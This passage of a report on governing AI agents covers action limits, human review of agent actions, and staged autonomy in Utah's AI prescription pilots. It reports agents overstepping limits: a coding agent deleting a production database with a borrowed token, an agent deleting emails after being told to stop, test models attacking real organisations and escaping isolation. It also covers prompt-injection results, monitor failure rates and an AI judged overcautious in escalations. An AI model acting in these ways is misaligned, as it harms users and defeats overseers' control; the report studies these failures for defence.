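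The refusal rates in *Ajar* are direct evidence that limits block legitimate actions, often many of them. They do not measure the resulting harm, because the rent payment was simulated and no real person was waiting for it. To find out whether a limit does more harm than good, a deployer would have to follow up on the cases the limit blocked and compare them with cases the system handled.

### Permitted actions that are harmful in combination

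An agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without breaking either rule. One of the IBM developers dealt with this by never letting the agent combine a confidential sales database with Google Search.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a general version of this rule, in which software outside the model records what the agent has done in a session and rejects any action that would complete a forbidden combination. To test the limits without relying on the model's judgement, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The rate of data theft in AgentDojo had ranged from 75% to 100%, depending on the type of task, and it fell to zero. Task completion fell by 8.6 points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

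The guarantee covers only the combinations of actions that someone thought to forbid, and only within one session. A company may easily think to forbid an agent from reading a confidential file and then emailing a stranger, but its agents can combine hundreds of actions, so it may miss other harmful combinations.

Agents that are safe alone can also be unsafe together. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested agents that each had CaMeL inside, and a few attacks still succeeded, at most 0.5% of them for any model. In every successful attack, one agent had treated some text as untrusted data and then passed it to a second agent as part of an instruction. A deployer that buys well-restricted agents from different vendors therefore still has to check what the agents send one another.

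### Wrong decisions inside the permitted set

An agent can still cause harm through actions it is permitted to take. *NOMOS*, which turns a company's written policies into enforced rules, cut the success rate of AgentDojo's banking attacks from 46.5% to zero for one model. But attackers still diverted some payments to other payees the user already knew. The rules allowed these payments, and the benchmark did not count them as successful attacks. In nine office tasks with another model, the agent deleted items on the attacker's orders. A success rate of zero therefore does not rule out harm, because the benchmark counts only attacks that achieve the goal it checks for.

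This kind of harm can happen without an attacker. An agent allowed to refund up to $5,000 a day could give that full amount to the wrong customers every day and lose more than $1.8 million in a year without breaking a rule. The daily limit caps each day's loss, but only review or a better model makes the decisions more accurate.

### Credentials broader than the task

The database deletion of April 2026 that IMDA's paper cites happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, but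 that volume held the production database.

The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway did not limit tokens by purpose, so this one could also delete data. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and it kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so a single request destroyed both in nine seconds. The newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

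According to Crane, the agent had written rules against destructive actions that nobody had asked for. Nothing enforced those rules. A token that worked only for domains would have blocked the deletion, whatever the model tried. A confirmation step that only a person could complete would have given someone a chance to stop it, and a backup stored elsewhere would have made the loss much smaller.

Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway, and he wrote as an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers. PocketOS had also left a credential where the agent could read it and had no recent backup elsewhere. The model wrote the "confession" in the title when Crane asked for an explanation, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the data has since been restored, so the lasting damage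 was smaller than Crane feared.

### Limits that are not in force

Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models by asking them to break into simulated companies, in environments meant to have no internet connection. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that some environments run by an outside partner had been online by mistake. Three models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. One reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

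Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The two victims Anthropic had been in touch with by July had not noticed the intrusions either.

The instructions were also poor. They wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and they did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It later concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. When it replayed parts of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked significantly less often. A clear written boundary might therefore have reduced the harm, though isolation would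 still have been necessary.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. The company now asks its testing partners to verify isolation before every test, state what is in and out of scope, and monitor the tests as they run.

Verification also has limits. In the same month as Anthropic's first disclosure, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. If an agent can find such flaws, it has more options than its deployer specified.

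## How is human review arranged, and how many errors does it catch?

Restrictions still allow some harmful actions and sometimes fail, so most deployers also have people check what the system does. How much this helps depends on when the reviewers check, what they can change and how often they notice mistakes.

### Five arrangements

The insurer can arrange human review of its claims agent in several ways. Under prior approval, each payment waits until a claims handler accepts it. Under monitoring, the agent pays at once while a handler watches and can stop it. With random sampling, a handler checks a small share of the payments afterwards. With escalation, the agent decides most claims itself and hands the rest to a handler. With a second independent reading, another person assesses the claim without seeing the first verdict.

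| Arrangement | Delay | Staff time | Can it prevent irreversible harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | every action waits | high | yes, if the reviewer notices |
| Monitoring | none unless someone steps in | high | only if the person is faster than the harm |
| Random sampling | none | low | no, but it can prevent repeats |
| Escalation | only escalated cases wait | low to moderate | only in cases that the system hands over |
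| Second independent reading | every case waits for both readers | about double | yes, if either reader notices and can block |

Human monitoring is often too slow for software. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an engineer watching the screen would have had that long to understand the request and stop it. Even a timely command to stop can fail. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting her emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

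Random sampling is cheap but gives little information about rare errors. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and the insurer checks a random sample of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that an auditor would need to check about 3,000 cases and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000.

Escalation works only if the system can identify doubtful cases. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated classifier checks risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the program escalates to the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user never sees an action that the classifier wrongly allows. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted, it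 allowed 17%.

Reviewing some of the cases an AI doesn't flag helps catch errors it misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on American food assistance, in which an AI flags cases that may contain a payment error. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing the flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 25.

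### How much the person can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human review arrangements by how much a person can influence the result. It borrows the idea of an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, in this case a person, and continue with the answer. A question counts as "real" if different answers can lead to different results, leaving aside the option of stopping the program.

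In trivial monitoring, the person gets no real questions from the program and can only let it run or stop it. In an endpoint action, the person answers exactly one question, and the answer is the result. In an involved interaction, the person answers more than one question, with no fixed limit, and the answers shape what the program does next. For example, a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject involves trivial monitoring. Offering several routes to choose from is an endpoint action. Working out the journey with the driver, from the departure time to the number of stops, is an involved interaction.

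By this definition, a claims handler who can only accept or refuse a finished payment is doing trivial monitoring, even though every payment needs approval. A user whose coding agent tries another approach after each refusal is in an involved interaction, even if the user clicks without reading. The classification therefore describes how much influence the design allows a person, who may use very little of it.

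Chiodo and colleagues sort the ways that review can fail into five categories:

- the machine, such as an input it cannot handle
- the workflow, such as too little time or power to intervene
- the interface, such as an output that the reviewer cannot understand
- the person, such as fatigue or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking
- outside pressure, such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands

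Trivial monitoring is expected to be especially prone to human failures because the person is passive. The interface matters a great deal for an endpoint action because the outcome depends on one decision. An involved interaction gives the person the most power, but it can tire them and let small biases build up. The categories come from consultations with startups and from earlier research, so they are useful as a checklist but do not show how common each failure is.

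Greater involvement also makes it harder to say who caused a bad result. Suppose a doctor answers 20 questions from a system before it reaches a diagnosis. The record of answers helps to explain the diagnosis, but it may be impossible to tell which answer, or which of the machine's steps between answers, led to a mistake. If the doctor only approves the final diagnosis, it is clear who approved it, but the machine's reasoning stays hidden. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. Their argument is conceptual, and a deployer could perhaps reduce the problem by rerunning the system with one answer changed.

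Assigning liability clearly can still be unfair. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the human driver received the first warning 0.2 seconds before impact. Chiodo and colleagues object that the driver was still held liable and the company was not. They recommend human oversight that goes beyond trivial monitoring where possible, and they want courts not to scapegoat reviewers for failures they could not control.

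### Doctors checking AI advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw doses supposedly recommended by an AI and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give them. The researchers had written all six recommendations and made two unsafe, with extreme doses.

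The physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92% if it includes cases where they asked for a senior opinion, assuming the senior doctor would have said no. They also stopped 29% of the 152 safe recommendations. When the nurse argued for an unsafe dose, the physicians gave way 5% of the time.

The conditions made unsafe doses easier to catch, because the doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the researchers had warned that the AI had been validated only on past data. The physicians did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, which suggests that they recognised a bad dose without checking again. They might have missed a subtler error.

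*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

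About a third of the AI's advice was wrong in both studies, so the frequency of errors does not explain the gap. A slightly wrong mammogram category is harder to recognise than an extreme dose. The physicians had also decided on a dose before they saw the AI's. A reviewer can even do worse with AI than without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell below its starting level when the AI's advice was wrong.

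### People approving the actions of software agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, so they do push back about the work itself.

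Other research suggests that many users approve requests to get rid of the prompts. In a small survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving, not growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned approvals off, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. In one of those 31, the agent asked to run a setup script whose name gave no indication of its effects.

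Anthropic also measured how many dangerous commands people catch. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

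Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. The fall within sessions is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

People catch more errors when approving requests is their only task. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then builds a harmlessly named file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. Reviewers who saw an ordinary prompt caught 45% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original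 instruction, the file's history and a statement of the combined effect caught 76%.

Yan tested 113 people without a software background on a simulated day in which an AI agent handled emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who approved or refused every action blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. Some of the approvals may have been deliberate, since not everyone would mind an agent buying a lounge pass.

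Reviewers can miss errors and still feel confident in the code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks did not catch. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. A deployer therefore cannot rely on reviewers to know when they have missed something.

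| Experiment | Reviewers | Harmful share of cases | Harmful cases caught | Good cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | 38 physicians | 2 in 6 | 83% | 29% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 20 volunteers | 1 in 2 | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 lay users | 7 in 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 1 in 2 | 45% | 8% |
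| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | 1 in 3, undetected by checks | 39% | not measured |
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | one prompt in a session | 14% | not reported |

The rate was lowest in the experiment where harmful requests were rarest, but the experiments differ in too many other ways for the table to show that rarity was the cause.

### Why people miss rare errors

Better evidence comes from experiments that change only how often a target appears. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

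One explanation is that people want more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. A reviewer who expects almost every payment to be fine tends to treat a doubtful one as fine too. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, write that earlier studies consistently attribute the effect mainly to this shift, and that it appears in radiologists and airport screeners as well as in novices. People may also give up searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

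The effect may be weaker for people who never learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which it appeared only when people received feedback, which kept confirming that nearly everything was fine. Reviewers of AI actions seldom get such feedback, but they usually know that errors are rare, and knowing this can be enough to produce the effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues analysed an experiment in which students were told how common cancerous cells were and then looked for them without feedback (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026). When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones.

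Checking less can also be rational as errors become rarer. Lijo models checking as a search. If a draft contains an error that takes κ minutes to find on average, a reviewer who checks for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer who spends 5 minutes on each draft catches 63% of the errors. If the number of drafts doubles and the reviewer has half as long for each, the rate falls to 39%.

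Suppose that an error takes up 10 minutes if the reviewer finds and repairs it, and 600 minutes if the reviewer misses it. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total time should catch about 92% of errors when one draft in ten is wrong, but only 58% when one in 50 is. When fewer than about one draft in 118 is wrong, checking no longer saves time. If a missed error takes up 60,000 minutes, checking saves time unless fewer than about one draft in 12,000 is wrong.

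This reasoning goes wrong if the reviewer trusts the system too much. Lijo tested an AI reviewer, not people, and told it that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they really did. The reviewer checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

### When a second reader helps

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, and either can block a case, together they catch 84%, because both miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). The real figure is likely to be lower, because reviewers with the same expectations tend to miss the same errors.

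The number of errors caught also depends on how the readers' verdicts are combined. When Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students, the group missed even more of the rare cancerous cells than a single student did, because the typical student was more likely to miss one than to spot it. Letting any one reader block a case avoids this but produces more false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that experiments have given conflicting results on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect.

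### Hours of review per error caught

Suppose an AI system handles 100,000 cases and gets one in 1,000 wrong, for a total of 100 errors. A reviewer who reads every case and catches 60% of the errors will catch 60 and miss 40. On average, the reviewer reads about 1,667 cases for each error caught (100,000 ÷ 60).

The review hours depend on the time per case. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the best display. The table uses these two times, and five minutes for a case that needs careful study. The last column shows what happens if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did.

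| Time per case | Total hours | Hours per error caught, at 60% | Hours per error caught, at 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds | 453 | 7.5 | 33 |
| 33 seconds | 922 | 15 | 68 |
| 5 minutes | 8,333 | 139 | 613 |

At $2 per review and a 60% catch rate, the insurer spends $3,333 to catch each error that would have lost it $5,000. If the catch rate falls below 40%, review costs more than it saves. An insurer that assumes a 60% rate without measuring it may be losing money on review while most of the harm still occurs.

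Reviewers also reject valid claims by mistake. If this reviewer rejects 1% of them, about 1,000 customers have to wait or appeal, while the reviewer catches 60 errors.

Targeted review saves time as well as money. Suppose software picks out 1,000 of the 100,000 cases, and these contain 80 of the 100 errors. At 33 seconds per case, the reviewer finishes in about nine hours and catches 48 errors. Reviewing every case would take 922 hours and catch 60. The reviewer may catch more than 48, because about one case in 12 is now wrong instead of one in 1,000. The 20 errors in the cases the software didn't pick go through unless someone samples those cases.

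### What improves review

The best-supported way to help reviewers catch more errors is to plant some for them to find. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Students found more of these Ts, without raising more false alarms, when the researchers added trials that often or always contained a T and then revealed the answer to each. Further experiments suggested that the added Ts helped by making Ts seem more common, and that they had to resemble the original ones. Many countries require airports to add images of weapons to luggage X-rays, mainly to train and monitor screeners.

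Epping and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 290 people who label medical images for prizes. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were cancerous. When half the cells in the test images mixed in with them were cancerous, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. In another method, people gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and the researchers corrected it using the test images. Groups of nine missed about 9% of the cancerous cells this way, compared with 28% when they answered yes or no.

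A deployer could plant errors in the approval queue, such as a fake refund to an unknown account. Fake refunds might not help reviewers notice a leaked medical file, so the planted errors should cover every kind of harm that matters. They also let the deployer measure the catch rate directly, which it cannot do from an approval rate of 97%.

Clearer prompts probably help too. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who saw the user's instruction and a full log of events caught 68% of the unsafe requests, compared with 45% for those who saw an ordinary prompt. Organising the same facts around the action's effect raised the rate to 76%, but that gain could be due to chance. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line.

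Showing people fewer prompts is less certain to work. Anthropic has reported that letting Claude Code run freely inside a sandbox cuts prompts by 84%, which should leave people more attention for the rest. But Yan found that people who set their own standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 and still blocked only 40% of the agent's unrequested actions. Most of their rules told the agent to ask for permission, and when it did, they approved more readily than people who had set no rules. They may have felt that their rules had already protected them.

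There is reason to have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the system's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer first. The physicians who chose a dose first did well, but that experiment had no comparison group who saw the AI's dose first. The drawback of this method is that the reviewer has to do the work the system was meant to save.

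The evidence on time is weaker. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but part of the difference must be the time it took to fix the defect. Skill also mattered. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects, and beginners resolved 17%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that reviewers may lose such skills if they only supervise, and they recommend rotating staff and giving them practice at the work itself. Their position paper does not test these remedies.

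Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. A claims handler who must justify every refusal to a manager, but no approvals, will learn to approve. Chiodo and colleagues list insufficient power and lack of courage among the ways that review fails, but none of the experiments here varied reviewers' authority.

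## How is autonomy widened in stages, and what does passing a stage show?

Reviewing every action takes many hours, so under staged autonomy a deployer does it only at first. As evidence of the system's reliability accumulates, the deployer supervises it less or allows it a wider range of actions.

Staging separates what an AI system is permitted to do from what it is capable of doing. An AI agent may be capable of renewing any prescription on the day a pharmacy installs it. The pharmacy can permit it to renew only hay fever tablets, hold every renewal for a pharmacist's approval, and lift the hold once several hundred renewals have gone well. The agent does not change when the hold ends. A new model that scores higher on medical exams should not get wider permission until it has its own record in the pharmacy.

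On Safin and Balta's scales, lifting the hold raises the agent's autonomy, because a person now monitors its actions instead of approving them. Adding blood thinners to its list of drugs doesn't change its autonomy, but it extends its operating domain to cases where a mistake does more damage. If errors rise after both changes are made in the same week, the pharmacy will not know which one to reverse.

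### Doctronic's agreement with Utah

Utah is trying this on real patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for a company for a limited time while it collects data, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. In October 2025, the office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot. The signed text is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The service went live in January 2026.

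A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. The chatbot then asks whether the drug is working, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it sends the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician.

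The AI cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It can renew only the drugs on a fixed list. The list attached to the agreement has 192 numbered entries, though reports give the number of drugs as 190, 191 or nearly 200. The entries include vitamin E, melatonin and ibuprofen, but also blood thinners such as apixaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

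According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also leaves out injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not clear-cut, because the same memo proposes that patients on apixaban or the diuretic chlorthalidone have current laboratory results on file.

Doctronic's plan has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends the renewal and a physician reviews every decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

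Medical Economics (2026) reported the first requirement as 250 reviews in each drug class, but the agreement requires only 250 patients in total, which is a much weaker test. The list has nine classes, so the reported requirement would mean 2,250 reviews, while 250 patients would average about 28 per class.

The plan names what Doctronic will measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no number that Doctronic must reach, so the state has to judge when the evidence is good enough. The state can also change the plan in writing. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases. If that is now the plan, physicians would check about 100 of those 1,000 patients instead of all.

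### Legion Health and Nolla Health

Utah has since approved a similar pilot with Legion Health, limited to psychiatric maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI cannot renew benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or controlled substances. It must escalate at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Unlike Doctronic's pilot, Legion's has numerical pass marks. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

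Nolla Health's pilot, which started in September 2026, goes further by letting its AI issue first prescriptions, but it is narrower in most other respects. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that it covers only topical treatments for non-severe acne in adults. The company told the publication that the AI can only select from treatment pathways approved in advance.

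| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | renew drugs on a list of about 190 | renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | start and renew topical acne treatments |
| Physician reviews before issue | first 250 patients | first 250 requests | first 100 patients |
| Physician reviews after issue | next 1,000 patients | next 1,000 requests | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
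| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals a month | random sample each month | sample each week |
| Agreement required | no number set | above 98%, then above 99% | not reported |

All three pilots fix the number of cases and the type of review in advance, which makes it harder for a company to declare success early. Doctronic's plan does not describe what would send the AI back from sampling to full review. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, but a rule that restored prior approval after, say, two dangerous renewals in a month would take effect faster and would not depend on anyone's willingness to shut down a popular service.

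### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing everything. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. TechTarget reports that in the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overcautious.

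Out of 100 typical requests, the AI recommended 72 renewals, of which the first physician accepted about 66 and questioned about 6. The AI escalated the other 28, and physicians thought about 19 of those needed a person and about 9 did not. The first physician therefore agreed with the AI's choice in about 85 cases.

A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and at least one of the two accepted 97% of all the recommended renewals. This figure is less reassuring than it seems, because nobody rechecked the 91% that the first physician had accepted, so the second review could only raise the rate. The second physician did accept two-thirds of the questioned renewals, which suggests that some of the first physicians' doubts were a matter of individual style.

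The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, makes the stronger claim that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Establishing this would require two physicians to judge the same ordinary cases without seeing each other's answers or the AI's, since second opinions on disputed cases cannot show it.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement as minor to moderate at worst, but the reviewers all worked for Doctronic, which benefits if the pilot advances. The sample so far is also small, and the state has started an independent review. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users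 unlikely.

In its slides, the state calls the AI's overcaution good. The overcaution sends doubtful renewals to a physician, but it also makes some patients wait needlessly for one. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the retuned system would then enter the next phase approving cases that the tested system had escalated, and the earlier results provide the least evidence about those cases.

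### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only once the service was live, and argued that every prescription renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. They warned that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

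The state refused the next day. The heads of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch. They said the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

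The reply is reasonable for the first phase, provided the physicians reviewed carefully, but it does not settle the dispute, because the plan is to remove that review. The American College of Physicians objected specifically to an AI approving renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. It pointed out that a refill request can be when a doctor notices that a patient is getting worse.

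The state tightened the pilot. In its May memo, the AI office proposed removing flecainide from the drug list, and according to the later slides, one drug has been removed. For apixaban and two similar drugs, the office proposed that the AI ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned surgery before each renewal, and escalate if any answer is yes. Patients would start with a 30-day supply and see a physician at about day 90. These proposals responded to concerns pharmacists and doctors had raised about particular drugs, not to the agreement rate.

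The office was less strict about medical records. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not kidney tests, blood pressure or a recent diagnosis. The office conceded in its memo that this information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. But it decided not to require access to a full record, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and ask those who decline why. It also observed that doctors themselves often renew prescriptions without a full record.

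Some critics would prefer a different route to autonomy. Bressman (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, called Utah's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Bressman does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards like those for doctors, who train for years before they get a licence. An opinion article in STAT News (2026) proposed licensing autonomous clinical AI. Utah's slides include a "digital residency" among the state's long-term options, modelled on the years new doctors spend working under supervision.

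In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. About a month later, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase, seven months after launch. The agreement, signed in October 2025, was to last 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, so on those terms it needed an extension to continue into November 2026. Meanwhile, the programme has grown. The Utah Department of Commerce has announced more health pilots and partnerships with outside evaluators, and the slides mention about 40 further proposals.

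### What a pass mark proves

Legion's first pass mark is more than 98% agreement, which allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. Four disagreements is a rate of 1.6%, but Legion may have been lucky, and its true rate over many thousands of requests could be higher. If the true rate were about 3.6%, one batch of 250 in 20 would still contain four disagreements or fewer. The result therefore rules out true rates above about 3.6% with 95% confidence, but does not rule out lower ones.

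The second test allows nine disagreements in 1,000 decisions. By the same calculation, that result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 1.6%. The larger batch gives a tighter limit, but a system can still pass both tests when physicians would disagree with more than one in 100 of its decisions.

The table gives the chance that a system passes each test, given its true rate of disagreement.

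| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | about 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | below 0.1% |

A system with a true disagreement rate of 2%, which is too high for even the first standard, would pass the first test 44% of the time. Reviewing the next 1,000 requests would almost certainly reveal the problem, but at that stage the AI would be issuing renewals before physicians reviewed them. On average, physicians would disagree with about 20 prescriptions that had already gone out.

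Doctronic's results would not have met Legion's standard. With 91% agreement, a batch of 250 recommended renewals would contain 22 or 23 disagreements, more than five times Legion's limit. Even the 97% figure falls short. The comparison doesn't show that Legion's AI is safer, because the drugs differ and the two companies may count agreement differently. If Legion could also call in a second physician whenever the first disagreed, its 98% standard would be much easier to reach.

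The calculation assumes that later patients resemble the early ones, which may not be true. The AI office notes that people who choose to use the service may be unusual. The overall rate of disagreement can also be low even when the rate for one type of drug is high. Five of the 192 entries on Doctronic's list are drugs that prevent blood clots. If patients were spread evenly over the list, six or seven of the first 250 would be taking one. Even if physicians agreed with the AI on all seven, the true rate of disagreement for those drugs could be as high as 35%. A separate quota for each risky class of drug would fix this but make the first phase longer.

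Detecting rare injuries takes far more cases. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases came to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in 420, or roughly 240 injuries per 100,000 patients. That rate would be alarming for a service that renews vitamins and hay fever tablets.

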